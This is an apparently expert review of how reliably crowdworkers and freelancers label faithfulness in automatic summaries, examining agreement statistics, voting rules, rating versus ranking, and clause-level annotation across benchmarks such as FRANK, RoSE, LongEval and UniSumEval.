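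Their results show how misleading agreement with the majority can be as a measure. For the BBC summaries by three programs, this agreement was between 70% and 72%, and the workers judged between 39% and 61% of the sentences faithful. Five people labeling at random in those proportions would reach about 70%, so the workers may have agreed hardly more than they would have by chance.

### The check against one expert

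Pagnoni and colleagues compared the majority verdict with the labels of one expert on 201 data points and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. They describe the sample as ten summaries from CNN/DailyMail and ten from the BBC, and they define a data point as a sentence, but 20 such summaries would contain only about 42 sentences, not 201.

The most likely explanation is that Pagnoni and colleagues sampled ten *articles* from each source and used every program's summary of each article. That would give 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries with about 158 sentences and 40 BBC summaries with one sentence each, for a total of about 198 sentences. If so, the check covers about 90 summaries but only 20 articles, and a single misunderstood article could affect several labels. They call the annotator a domain expert but don't describe the person's background, so readers cannot tell whether the expert helped write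 the definitions that the workers learned in training, which would make agreement more likely.

Combining the two sources also makes a high kappa easier to get. Nearly all the BBC sentences contained errors, while the estimates above imply that only about 15% of the CNN/DailyMail sentences did. Someone who flagged every BBC sentence and passed all the others, without reading any articles, would reach a kappa of about 0.6 against the reference labels. When Pagnoni and colleagues tested automatic measures, they found that a measure could appear to track human judgments just because its scores differed between sources and programs. They adjusted their correlations for this problem, but not their agreement figures.

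For comparison, they cite *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), in which workers without special training judged 50 summaries containing 140 sentences. Workers earned $0.20 per summary and marked each sentence as correct, incorrect or unclear. To help them, the interface highlighted the article sentence that shared the most words with the one they were judging. Two people from the researchers' lab labelled the same sentences and merged their labels into a reference.

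Falke and colleagues collected 14 crowd labels per sentence to find out how many workers they needed. Pagnoni and colleagues read the kappa between the combined crowd labels and the reference as about 0.65 with three workers. It levelled off at 0.74 with nine. Pagnoni and colleagues conclude that their own procedure gets better labels from fewer workers.

Their training probably helped, but the difference between 0.65 and 0.86 overstates how much. Falke and colleagues used only CNN/DailyMail, so their kappa was not raised by a second source full of errors. A kappa of 0.86 on 201 sentences means the expert and the majority disagreed about roughly a dozen of them. If those disagreements were spread evenly over the sample, kappa for the CNN/DailyMail sentences alone would be about 0.77. That is still well above the 0.65 that the same number of untrained workers achieved, but close to what nine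 untrained workers achieved. Falke and colleagues also combined labels with a statistical model that estimates how reliable each worker is, whereas Pagnoni and colleagues took a simple majority.

Even after training, the workers did not agree especially well with one another. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) put both datasets into a common benchmark and calculated a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53 for FRANK and 0.65 for the data from Falke and colleagues. The two datasets contain different proportions of faithful summaries, so these figures do not show that the untrained workers were better. But the moderate agreement among FRANK's workers does raise the question of how, as a group, they can agree so well with an expert.

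### When a majority is better than its members

Suppose three judges work independently and each has an 80% chance of catching an error. All three catch it 51% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two catch it 38% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority catches 90% of errors. Two judges can outvote one who misses an error or raises a false alarm. Majority voting can therefore explain why FRANK's majority labels are better than the agreement among individual workers suggests.

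For errors that most judges miss, voting has the opposite effect. If each judge has only a 40% chance of catching an error, the majority catches 35%, fewer than one judge alone. Counting a sentence as unfaithful if any judge flags it would catch 78% of these errors (1 − 0.6³), but it would also produce more false alarms. The last column of the table assumes that each judge wrongly flags 10% of faithful sentences.

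| Rule | Easy errors caught | Hard errors caught | Faithful sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 35% | 3% |
| Any flag | 99% | 78% | 27% |

In 1,000 sentences with 100 hard errors, the majority rule would produce 35 correct flags and about 25 false alarms. Counting any flag would produce 78 correct flags and about 244 false alarms. These labels are too unreliable to serve as a reference, but they would give a more careful reader a good list of candidates to check.

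Real errors vary in difficulty, which weakens the case for voting even if the average judge is good. Suppose judges catch three quarters of errors 95% of the time and the remaining quarter only 35% of the time. They still average 80%, but the majority catches 82% of errors, rather than the 90% it would catch if all errors were equally difficult. The majority catches only 28% of the hard errors, which account for nearly all the errors it misses.

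Workers in FRANK tended to miss coreference errors. When two workers chose this type of error and the third disagreed, the third marked the sentence as free of errors in 69.7% of cases, a much higher share than for other types. Workers often made this mistake in the tutorial too, although the instructions described it explicitly. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that people who have just read the article know whom a pronoun refers to and don't notice that the summary never introduces that person.

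The 69.7% probably understates the problem, because majority voting discards errors that only one of the three workers noticed, and no voting rule can recover errors that all three missed. An expert who has also just read the article might miss the same ones.

*Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) used FRANK's labels to screen new crowdworkers. They had to pass a test of sentences on which all of FRANK's workers had agreed, and similar sentences appeared among their later tasks. A test like this is a good way to exclude careless workers, who were the majority in that study's open round. But it would also penalize a new worker for noticing an error that all of FRANK's workers had missed, such as a pronoun with no referent.

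### Voting rules in later benchmarks

Researchers who reuse these datasets combine several people's judgments into one label in different ways. Laban and colleagues count a FRANK summary as faithful if most of its workers found no error in it. In the same benchmark, they count a SummEval summary as faithful only if every annotator gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency, so one lower score makes it unfaithful. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) collected three new crowd labels for each of a set of existing examples and tried both a majority rule and a strict rule, under which a single flag was enough to label an example unfaithful.

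A summary's label also depends on whether the vote comes before or after the sentences are combined. *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark that includes FRANK, takes the majority label for each sentence and counts the summary as faithful if every sentence is labeled faithful. Suppose one worker flags only the first sentence of a summary, another flags only the second, and a third flags nothing. The summary is unfaithful under the rule that Laban and colleagues use, because two of the three workers found an error, but faithful under the rule in *TRUE*, because no sentence has more than one flag.

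Pagnoni and colleagues also count votes sentence by sentence, and they find 40% of their summaries free of errors, compared with 33.2% in the benchmark by Laban and colleagues. The different rules could explain part of this gap. However, *TRUE* also reports 33.2% for a subset of FRANK, although its stated rule should normally let more summaries pass.

### Whether error types make judgments more objective

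Pagnoni and colleagues changed several things at once. Their workers judged sentences instead of whole summaries, learned a list of error types, and went through training and continuing checks. They say they moved to sentences because workers in a pilot study agreed less when rating full summaries on a scale. Isolating the effect of the error types would have required a second group with the same training and sentences but only the yes/no question. Without that group, the 0.86 supports the procedure as a whole but is little evidence of what the types contributed.

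Learning the error types may well have helped workers even when they answered only yes or no, because practice in looking for wrong dates and reversed sequences of events gave them a kind of checklist. This is possible despite weak agreement on the types, since two people can agree that a sentence is wrong and disagree about why. If a summary of the vaccine text claimed that the FDA had praised the Ebola vaccine, two workers could both correctly flag the sentence, but one might call it a predicate error, because the article has "approved", and the other might call it out-of-article information.

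But weak agreement casts doubt on how well defined the error types are. Kappa for error type was 0.39, and Pagnoni and colleagues calculated it only for sentences that all three workers had flagged. These were probably the clearest errors, so agreement on types would likely have been lower with the rest included. Workers often confused predicate and circumstance errors with out-of-article information. Pagnoni and colleagues attribute this to different views of whether the article allows a reader to verify a relation, and much the same uncertainty makes the yes/no question hard.

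Annotators in later work have also had trouble agreeing on error types. *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* used a simplified version of FRANK's list because agreement on the original types was low. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked the words that contained errors. With one group's marks as the reference, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.34 when the marks only had to overlap and 0.20 when the error type also had to match. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared rounds of human annotation of translations and found an overlap F1 of at most 0.51, with extremely low agreement on the rarer types. The last two tasks were harder than FRANK's because annotators had to find the exact words.

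*Input Matters* (2025), a study of basketball summaries, reports much higher agreement on error types, at 80.3%. The annotators had detailed guidelines and could check each claim against a record of every play, which leaves less to interpretation than a news article does. But one of the two annotators was an author of the study, and the other labelled only nine of the 180 summaries.

Unreliable type labels matter most for one of FRANK's main purposes, finding out which kinds of error each automatic measure can detect. Pagnoni and colleagues divided the types into three groups, left out one group at a time and measured how each measure's correlation with the human judgments changed. They concluded, for example, that BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in the summary and the article, mainly detects unverifiable content and is poor at detecting wrong predicates,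 entities and circumstances. But the workers' most common confusion was between types from these two groups. If many of the "out of article" errors were really wrong predicates, BERTScore may be better at detecting wrong predicates than the analysis suggests.

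## Rating against ranking: how reliably crowdworkers repeat their judgments

FRANK combined training, single-sentence judgments and a list of error types, so it can't show how much the form of the question matters. Tang and colleagues tested this more directly by recruiting and paying all their MTurk workers in the same way and varying what they asked about the summaries.

They took 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum, the collection of BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues used, and had four programs summarise each article. Workers earned $5 for each block of five articles and their 20 summaries, which took about 20 minutes. To qualify, they needed an approval rate of at least 98% on 500 or more earlier tasks, the same kind of filter as in SummEval.

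### Four ways of asking

In two of the four formats, workers rated each summary's consistency, either from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("very good") or from 1 to 10.

The third was best-worst scaling, in which workers pick the most and the least consistent of four summaries of an article. These two choices settle the order of five of the six possible pairs. If a worker picks A as best and D as worst, then A ranks above the other three and D ranks below B and C, which leaves only B and C unordered. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, turn the choices into scores by subtracting the percentage of times an item was chosen as worst from the percentage of times it was chosen as best. A program whose summaries workers chose as best 40% of the time and as worst 15% would score 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1.

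In the fourth format, workers also scored the gap between the summaries they picked as best and worst on a three-point scale. Tang and colleagues weighted the final ranking by these scores, presumably so that a clear difference would count for more than a slight one.

### Agreement on summaries and agreement on programs

Krippendorff's alpha measures whether workers agree about individual summaries. To test whether they would also rank the four programs in the same order, Tang and colleagues used split-half reliability. This method divides the judgments into two groups, calculates each program's average score in each group, and correlates the two sets of averages. A value near 1 means that both groups of workers would compare the programs in nearly the same way. Tang and colleagues followed the block design in Steen and Markert's *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021). Steen and Markert made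 sure that the two halves had no workers or articles in common, so that each half resembled an independent run of the study. They repeated the split 1,000 times and averaged the results.

| | Alpha, CNN/DailyMail | Alpha, XSum | Split-half, CNN/DailyMail | Split-half, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Ratings, 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
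| Best-worst scaling with gap scores | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

On CNN/DailyMail, workers who rated summaries from 1 to 5 agreed barely more than chance. Best-worst scaling did better, and adding the gap scores improved it further. On XSum, the format mattered much less, and the five-point scale had slightly higher split-half reliability than plain best-worst scaling.

Ranking is probably more reliable partly because it removes the effect of differences in workers' strictness. If one worker gives four summaries 5, 4, 4 and 3 and another gives them 4, 3, 3 and 2, they disagree about every score but would choose the same best and worst. Tang and colleagues measured how much two workers' score ranges overlapped on the same block. The average overlap on the five-point scale was 67% for CNN/DailyMail and 88% for XSum, so differences in strictness probably reduced the reliability of ratings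 more on CNN/DailyMail.

Tang and colleagues offer another explanation. Workers gave most CNN/DailyMail summaries a 4 or a 5, and having to choose may make them look for differences that a rating lets them ignore. But Steen and Markert found something close to the opposite when they asked workers about repetition in CNN/DailyMail summaries. Most of the summaries had none, and ranking them gave a lower alpha than rating them (0.18 against 0.27). Some workers complained that the summaries were hard to rank. For coherence, where the summaries differed more, ranking gave the higher alpha (0.43 against 0.22).

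The instructions for best-worst scaling required workers to choose even if all four summaries seemed equally consistent. A worker who finds no errors has to decide on some other basis, and may well pick the summary that reads best. If workers share tastes, their choices will agree, and both alpha and split-half reliability will rise without the labels becoming more accurate. Tang and colleagues did not compare the workers' choices with expert labels, so their results can't rule this out.

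### Repeating the work a week later

Two workers who give a summary different scores may have different standards, or each may be unsure and pick a number more or less at random. Having each worker judge the same items again helps distinguish these explanations, but researchers rarely do this. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported a retest.

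Tang and colleagues asked workers to redo their annotations one week after finishing. They gave no advance notice, so workers had no reason to memorise their answers. Forty-three workers repeated 860 annotations, and their ratings on the five-point scale changed by 0.92 points on average.

Two different workers rating the same summary differed by about 1.1 points on CNN/DailyMail and 1.4 on XSum, by a rough estimate from the alphas and the spread of the scores. Workers therefore disagreed with their own earlier ratings about three quarters as much as with other people's. A good part of the disagreement must have been noise in each worker's judgment, which clearer standards alone would not remove.

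Ratings seem to be more stable in some other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators compared pairs of language model responses on a five-point scale, and their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points when they saw the same pairs again. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had workers rate how positive or negative words and phrases were on a nine-point scale. Workers changed 37% of their repeated ratings, by 1.27 points on average, or about 0.47 points over all repeated ratings. That is 6% of the length of the scale, compared with 23% for the faithfulness ratings. However, some of those repeats came only minutes after the first rating, and judging a word is much easier than checking a summary against an article. Abercrombie and colleagues found in *Consistency is Key* (2025) that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four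 language tasks.

Tang and colleagues report no retest figure for best-worst scaling. It may be more stable than rating, because a worker who becomes stricter over a week can still rank the summaries in the same order.

### How poor labels can produce a dependable ranking

An alpha of 0.29 and a split-half reliability of 0.92 can describe the same data. Suppose every summary by program A deserves a 4, every summary by program B deserves a 3, and workers are equally likely to give the deserved score, one point more, or one point less. If a worker rates one summary from each program, B will score higher one time in nine and tie with A two times in nine. Alpha for these ratings, calculated with squared differences, is about 0.27.

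Now suppose a group of workers rates 50 summaries from each program. The errors largely cancel out, so each program's average will usually fall within a quarter of a point of the correct value. B could overtake A only if the errors shifted the gap between the averages by a full point, which practically never happens. A second group rating another 50 summaries from each program would also put A first. But the individual labels are still poor. Even if three workers rate every summary, their average will be off by two thirds of a point or more for 30% of summaries.

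Averaging removes only errors that differ from one judgment to the next. If workers share a preference that has nothing to do with the question, both halves of the data will contain it. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, for example, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had workers score summaries by 12 programs according to how much they liked them, without seeing the articles. Workers also scored the same summaries with the articles in front of them, for how well they covered the important information. The programs' average scores in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.93, and in both tasks programs that wrote longer summaries scored higher. Those workers were judging coverage, but a liking for certain kinds of text could affect a ranking for faithfulness in the same way.

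The split-half figures for XSum also need some caution because they rest on only four programs. On the five-point scale, BERTSUM averaged 2.79 and the other three between 3.29 and 3.43. With one program so far behind, two halves will correlate strongly as long as it comes last in both, however the other three are ordered. BART came first and BERTSUM last on XSum in every format for which Tang and colleagues list averages, but PEGASUS came second on the five-point scale, and ProphetNet came second on the ten-point scale and under best-worst scaling. The workers' judgments are good enough to identify the weakest of these programs, but not the more faithful of two similar ones.

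### Using the rankings and using the labels

Researchers who only want to compare programs can tolerate a low alpha if they collect enough judgments from enough people. Steen and Markert found that, for a fixed budget, getting one judgment on each of many summaries is better than getting several on each of a few. They also warn against relying on too few annotators. In simulations where three people judged everything and the programs were equally good, standard tests found a significant difference about 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%, because the tests treated judgments shaped by the same annotator's preferences as independent evidence.

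Testing a program that checks individual summaries, however, requires each label to be right. If the workers' errors were random, even a checker that gave every summary the score it deserved would have a correlation of only about 0.35 with the average of three five-point ratings on CNN/DailyMail, and 0.68 on XSum. A researcher could easily conclude that the checker was poor. On the same assumption, raising the reliability of the averages to 0.8 would take about 14 workers per summary on XSum and more than 80 on CNN/DailyMail. CNN/DailyMail would need so many partly because few of its summaries had serious errors, which left little real variation for workers to agree on.

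Best-worst scaling needs fewer workers, but a ranking doesn't show whether the best summary is free of errors. FRANK's workers found errors in 92% of the BBC summaries. If Tang and colleagues' programs did no better, and made their errors independently, all four summaries, including the one workers chose as best, would be unfaithful for about 72% of articles (0.92⁴). On CNN/DailyMail, where FRANK's figure was 43%, all four would be faithful for about 11% of articles (0.57⁴), but workers would still have to name one as the worst. Scoring the gap doesn't solve this, because four flawless summaries and four equally bad ones both produce a small gap.

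The choices also can't be compared across articles. Kiritchenko and Mohammad put each word or phrase in eight sets of four, which linked all the items on one scale. Tang and colleagues' workers compared each summary only with the other three of the same article, so a summary ranked last for one article may be more faithful than one ranked first for another. Deciding whether a summary is safe to publish would require a further question, such as whether the best one contains any errors.

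### RoSE: high agreement on a narrower question

Crowdworkers can agree much better than this if the question is narrow enough. For RoSE, a benchmark with about 22,000 labelled summaries, Liu and colleagues split human-written reference summaries into statements of one fact each. MTurk workers who had passed a qualification test then decided whether each fact appeared in a program's summary. Alpha was 0.75 for facts and 0.76 for whole summaries.

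When Liu and colleagues asked the same pool of workers for scores from 1 to 5, alpha was much lower. It was 0.35 for how much they liked a summary without seeing the article, 0.27 for how closely it matched the reference summary, and 0.22 for how well it covered the article. This is good evidence that the task, and not only the workers, can cause low agreement. The most useful comparison is between 0.75 and 0.27, since both come from tasks that compare a program's summary with a reference summary.

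The high alpha measures agreement on only part of the work, though. Liu and colleagues wrote the lists of facts themselves, and they acknowledge that other people might have divided the summaries differently. Workers never had to decide what counted as a separate fact. They only had to look for each listed fact in a short summary.

More importantly, RoSE measures how much of a reference summary a program's summary covers, not whether the program's summary is faithful. Suppose the reference summary of the swimming-pool article says that the council voted to close the pool and that it will shut at the end of March. A program's summary that includes both facts and invents a protest outside the town hall gets full marks for coverage. Liu and colleagues also calculate a score that penalises length, but it would penalise a true extra sentence as much as an invented one. To test faithfulness, workers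 would have to look in the article for each fact in the program's summary, which takes longer and often requires them to decide what the article implies. Breaking summaries into small units may still help with that task, as later work on long summaries explores, but we can't infer from the 0.75 how well workers would agree on it.

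## LongEval: judging summaries of long documents

Checking facts against the source gets harder as the source gets longer. For LONGEVAL, Krishna and colleagues used science fiction stories averaging about 5,200 words and biomedical papers averaging about 3,100. In the earlier studies, the CNN/DailyMail articles average about 800 words and the BBC articles about 440.

To check a statement against a long source, an annotator has to find the relevant passage and may need to remember others to understand it. For example, a story might call someone only "the captain" thousands of words after giving his name. Unsupported statements take the most work because the annotator has to check the whole source, while a single passage can show that a statement is supported. An annotator who stops searching too early may flag a faithful statement, and one who assumes that a plausible detail appears somewhere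 in the source may miss an error.

Long documents also tend to have long summaries. The summaries of the science fiction stories average 227 words, or very roughly 23 clauses. If each clause had a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, only about 31% of such summaries would be free of errors (0.95²³). A yes/no label for the whole summary would then barely distinguish good summarisers from bad ones.

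### How researchers had been judging long summaries

Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers from June 2018 to September 2022 that tested summarisers on datasets with summaries averaging at least 150 words. In 118 of the papers (73%), nobody judged the long summaries. Of these, 101 had no human evaluation, and 17 had people judge only short summaries from other datasets.

In the other 44 papers, people did judge long summaries, but readers usually can't tell how reliable the judgments were. Only 12 papers reported agreement, nine published their instructions or interface, and two released the individual judgments. Most of the 44 covered fewer than 50 summaries. When Krishna and colleagues asked for the raw judgments of summaries of biomedical papers from the PubMed database, authors mentioned lost access or compliance rules as reasons for not sharing them.

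Annotators judged each summary as a whole in 37 of the 44 papers. They rated it in 24 papers and compared it with another summary in 13. Annotators judged smaller parts of a summary separately in only six papers. None of the papers justified its choice between the two approaches, so Krishna and colleagues compared them.

### A screening test with known answers

To find annotators, Krishna and colleagues showed candidates a story and a summary with one clause highlighted, and asked whether the story supported that clause. They had altered half of the clauses by negating them or swapping a name, and checked by hand that the altered versions were false, so guessing would score 50%.

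The first candidates were MTurk workers with approval ratings above 90% and Amazon's "Master's" qualification. They scored 62%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.15. Freelancers from Upwork with professional writing experience scored 90%, with a kappa of 0.71. Guessing would score 50%, so the MTurk workers achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over guessing, and the freelancers achieved 80%.

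Nine freelancers took the test, and the three who scored below 85% were not hired. Krishna and colleagues don't say whether the 90% is the average for all nine or only for the six they hired. But even if it covers only the six, and the other three did no better than guessing, the nine would have averaged about 77%. The gap between the groups is too large for this selection to explain.

Because the correct answers are known, the test also shows how agreement relates to accuracy. If annotators made mistakes independently, and equally often on true and false clauses, an accuracy of 62% would give a kappa of 0.06, and 90% would give 0.64. Both actual kappas are somewhat higher, so annotators probably tended to get the same clauses wrong. If so, majority voting would help less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

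The 90% figure probably overstates how well freelancers judge real summaries. A negated clause contradicts the story outright, and a swapped name is easy to look up. Summarization programs also make errors that are harder to judge, such as giving a character a motive that the story only hints at.

### Scoring a summary clause by clause

For the main study, Krishna and colleagues split the sentences of each summary at conjunctions and punctuation, which mostly produced clauses. They had found that whole sentences contained too much information for a single judgment. Three annotators marked each clause as supported (1) or unsupported (0), and each annotator's score for the summary was the average:

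faithfulness score = (sum of the clause labels) / (number of clauses)

The swimming-pool summary has three clauses, and the article supports only the vote to close the pool, so the score is 1/3, or 33 on a 100-point scale. Scoring by sentence would give the same summary 0. Every clause counts equally, so a wrong date in a passing remark lowers the score as much as misidentifying a murderer. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the importance of a clause depends on the subject and the reader.

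They compared these fine-grained scores with coarse ones, in which three annotators rated each summary as a whole. The 120 summaries came from two datasets, SQuALITY (the science fiction stories) and PubMed. Some were written by people and others by programs. The programs copied heavily from the PubMed papers, so for half of their summaries Krishna and colleagues blocked them from copying six words in a row.

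The table gives the standard deviation of the three annotators' scores for the same summary, averaged over summaries and converted to a 100-point scale.

| | Coarse | Fine-grained |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, copying limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Krishna and colleagues conclude that annotators agree better when they judge clauses, and recommend fine-grained annotation for long summaries.

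### Whether the smaller spread means better judgments

Averaging many judgments reduces spread even if none of them is any good. If three annotators tossed a coin for each of 23 clauses, most of their scores would be fairly close to 50, and the spread between them would average 7 to 10 points, depending on how it is calculated. That is lower than any of the coarse figures in the table and about the same as the 9.3 for PubMed summaries with limited copying.

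On SQuALITY, all three annotators gave the same label to 82% of clauses, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.74. On PubMed, all three agreed on 74% of clauses, with a kappa of 0.53. These figures are better evidence of careful judgment than the small spread, but there are no equivalent figures for the coarse ratings, so they can't show that either format is better.

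They do help explain the spread. If disagreements were scattered at random over the clauses, the clause-level figures would imply a spread of 4 or 5 points on SQuALITY and 5 or 6 on PubMed. The actual spreads are a little larger, probably because some annotators were stricter than others throughout a summary, a difference that averaging over more clauses doesn't remove.

The average spread of 11.8 points for coarse PubMed ratings is also consistent with annotators mostly agreeing to within one step on the rating scale. According to the instructions, they rated each summary from 0 to 5, so one step is worth 20 points out of 100. If two annotators choose the same rating and the third is one step away, the spread is between 9 and 12 points.

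Different annotators gave the coarse and clause-level scores, so the format was not the only thing that changed. For SQuALITY, Krishna and colleagues took the coarse scores from the original dataset study, in which freelancers who had helped create the dataset rated summaries from 1 to 100. The new clause annotators had passed the screening test and saw highlighted passages in the story. For PubMed, Krishna and colleagues collected both sets of scores themselves, but from different people, because judging the clauses first might have influenced the overall ratings. The PubMed fall from 11.8 to 7.3 is therefore the fairer comparison, although with only three people in each group, one unusually strict rater could account for much of it.

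A second analysis gives stronger support for fine-grained annotation. Krishna and colleagues repeatedly drew annotators at random for each summary and recalculated how well automatic measures correlated with the human scores. On PubMed, the uncertainty in the correlations averaged 0.15 with fine-grained scores and 0.35 with coarse ones. Annotators who scored at random would do badly on this test, because their scores would differ between summaries only by chance and the correlations would change with every draw. The result suggests that fine-grained scores distinguish summaries more consistently, but not that they are more accurate.

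On SQuALITY and on the PubMed summaries with limited copying, the summarisers ranked in the same order under both formats, with people first. On the other PubMed summaries, a program called LongT5 scored higher than people because it copied so much from the papers. Coarse ratings may be enough for researchers who only want to know which program is more faithful. Clause labels also show where the errors are, so other people can check them.

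### Judging half the clauses

In a later experiment by Krishna and colleagues, annotators making fine-grained judgments took a median of 41 seconds per clause, so a summary with 23 clauses would take roughly 16 minutes. For the coarse ratings, the instructions gave annotators 35 minutes to read a paper and rate three summaries of it.

To test whether annotators could label fewer clauses, Krishna and colleagues took the completed labels and kept a separate random selection of clauses for each annotator. The ranking of summaries based on half of the clauses had a Kendall's tau of between 0.78 and 0.89 with the ranking based on all of them. The correlation is high partly because the full set contains the same half, including any labelling mistakes. The ranking based on half of the clauses would probably agree less well with one from a second group of annotators who judged every clause.

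Keeping half of the clauses increased the spread between annotators by 30% to 40%. If the spread came only from scattered disagreements, halving the clauses would increase it by at least 41% (a factor of √2), and by more when annotators judge different clauses. The smaller increase again suggests that some of the spread comes from consistent differences in strictness. With 30% or fewer of the clauses, the fine-grained scores for PubMed varied more than the coarse ones.

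Krishna and colleagues warn that judging only part of a summary may not work well when errors are rare, but they did not consider this a problem for the summarisers of the time, which made many errors. It is more of a problem now that summarisers make fewer. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the source supports 96.4% of the facts in GPT-5's summaries of conversations. At that rate, a summary with 23 clauses has about one error. If three annotators each judge a different random half, there is a 50% chance that fewer than two will see the clause with the error, and a 12.5% chance that none will.

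### Highlighting the evidence

Highlighting the passages that match the part of the summary under review can also save annotators time. Researchers working on short news articles had recommended this, and Krishna and colleagues tested it on long stories. To choose a program for selecting the passages, they first marked the supporting sentences for 125 clauses by hand and checked which programs could find them. SuperPAL did best, with the right sentence among its top three suggestions 61% of the time, compared with 47% for the next best program.

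They then altered 50 clauses in human-written summaries, much as in the screening test, and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Annotators judged the clauses with no highlights, with SuperPAL's highlights, or with highlights the researchers had chosen by hand.

| | No highlights | SuperPAL's highlights | Highlights chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
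| Median seconds per clause | 41 | 48 | 40 |
| Median seconds, first five clauses | 116 | 85 | 60 |

Highlights made no real difference to accuracy. A better program for choosing them would not have changed this, since even passages chosen by hand didn't help. However, annotators scored 93% without highlights, which left little room to improve, so highlights might still help with errors that are harder to spot. Highlights did save time on the first few clauses of a summary, but after that annotators knew the story and no longer needed them.

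Five annotators from the main study, who had seen highlights on real program-written summaries, also answered a questionnaire. Four found the highlights useful only sometimes, mainly when a summary was mostly correct or copied its wording from the source. Highlights are least useful for unsupported clauses, because there is no supporting passage to highlight. An annotator who sees only irrelevant passages can't tell whether the clause is false or the highlights missed the evidence, and has to search the source anyway. Four of the five regularly searched for keywords, including names and synonyms, and the fifth did so only for PubMed.

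Almost all of the annotators said they had to read the whole document first. Highlighted passages sometimes left out a character's name or mixed up similar objects from different parts of a story. In the scientific papers, a highlighted finding might come from earlier research that the paper discussed. One annotator started by skimming but decided that reading everything was easier. Krishna and colleagues recommend telling annotators to read the full source, and warn that relying on highlights could bias their judgments.

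### When annotators see a program's verdict

In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) gave annotators much more help. They had nine programs summarise 25 texts from each of nine sources, and three MTurk workers judged every summary sentence. The workers had all correctly answered all ten questions on an English comprehension test. For each sentence, they saw the 30% of the original text that was most similar to it, along with a verdict from the language model Claude 2.1 and its reason.

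The table compares their Krippendorff's alpha with the Fleiss' kappa of the freelancers in LONGEVAL, which is nearly the same measure for yes/no labels.

| Source | Average words | Freelancers, LONGEVAL | MTurk workers with AI help, *UniSumEval* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 6,264 | | 0.49 |
| Science fiction stories | 5,194 and 6,085 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Biomedical papers | 3,092 and 3,220 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
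| Interviews | 1,635 | | 0.43 |
| Meetings | 978 | | 0.65 |
| News articles | 674 | | 0.63 |
| Booking conversations | 252 | | 0.66 |
| Everyday conversations | 154 | | 0.78 |
| How-to articles | 66 | | 0.78 |

In *UniSumEval*, alpha was below 0.5 for every source averaging more than 1,600 words and above 0.6 for every shorter one. Errors were about as common for most of the long sources as for the short ones, so their frequency can't explain the difference. The exception is government reports, where only about 3.5% of sentences had errors, which would lower alpha. Length is probably not the whole explanation either, because a scientific paper is harder to understand than a conversation about booking a hotel, even at the same length.

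The freelancers' higher figures are not directly comparable because they judged clauses instead of sentences, and the summaries came from older programs, which made more errors. Rare errors also account for part of the difference between the two LONGEVAL datasets. A version of kappa that always sets chance agreement at 50% fell only from 0.76 on the stories to 0.65 on the papers.

Lee and colleagues also tested how much each kind of help contributed. With highlighting alone, alpha was 0.28. It rose to 0.55 when workers also saw Claude's verdict, and to 0.63 when they saw its reason too. But showing three people the same answer makes them more likely to agree whether or not the answer is right. Lee and colleagues reply that workers did not accept Claude's verdicts blindly. The study included checks with known answers to catch workers who did, and workers overruled 19.3% of the errors Claude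 flagged and 2.6% of its passing verdicts.

Those figures roughly imply a kappa of about 0.75 between the workers and Claude, higher than the average alpha of 0.60 among the workers. If the workers shared only the verdict they saw, and overruled it independently at the reported rates, their kappa with one another would be about 0.57. The shared verdict alone could therefore account for nearly all of their agreement.

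The labels may still be good, because Claude may usually have been right. But the agreement figure is no longer evidence that three people independently read the source and reached the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues compare their alpha of 0.65 on meetings with the linguists' 0.40 in *TofuEval*, an earlier benchmark, and present this as a success for AI help. The help certainly raised agreement, but to find out whether the crowdworkers' labels were also more accurate than the linguists', someone who hadn't seen the verdicts would have to provide answers to check them against.

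### Shortening the source

Annotators can also check each statement against only part of the source. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, using 16 novels that averaged about 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Each model received a whole novel and wrote a short summary in answer to a question about one section of about 4,000 tokens. Annotators then checked the summary against that section alone.

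Even with so little to read, crowdworkers did poorly. Three MTurk workers judged each sentence after passing an English test that resembled the task. On a sample of 600 judgments, their majority vote matched 67.8% of the labels that three graduate students in language processing had agreed on through discussion. The workers' agreement with each other was 0.47 on AC1, another coefficient that corrects for chance. This result is consistent with the screening test in LONGEVAL, since three independent workers who were each 62% accurate would reach 68% by majority vote. GPT-4o, also given only the section, scored 91.6%.

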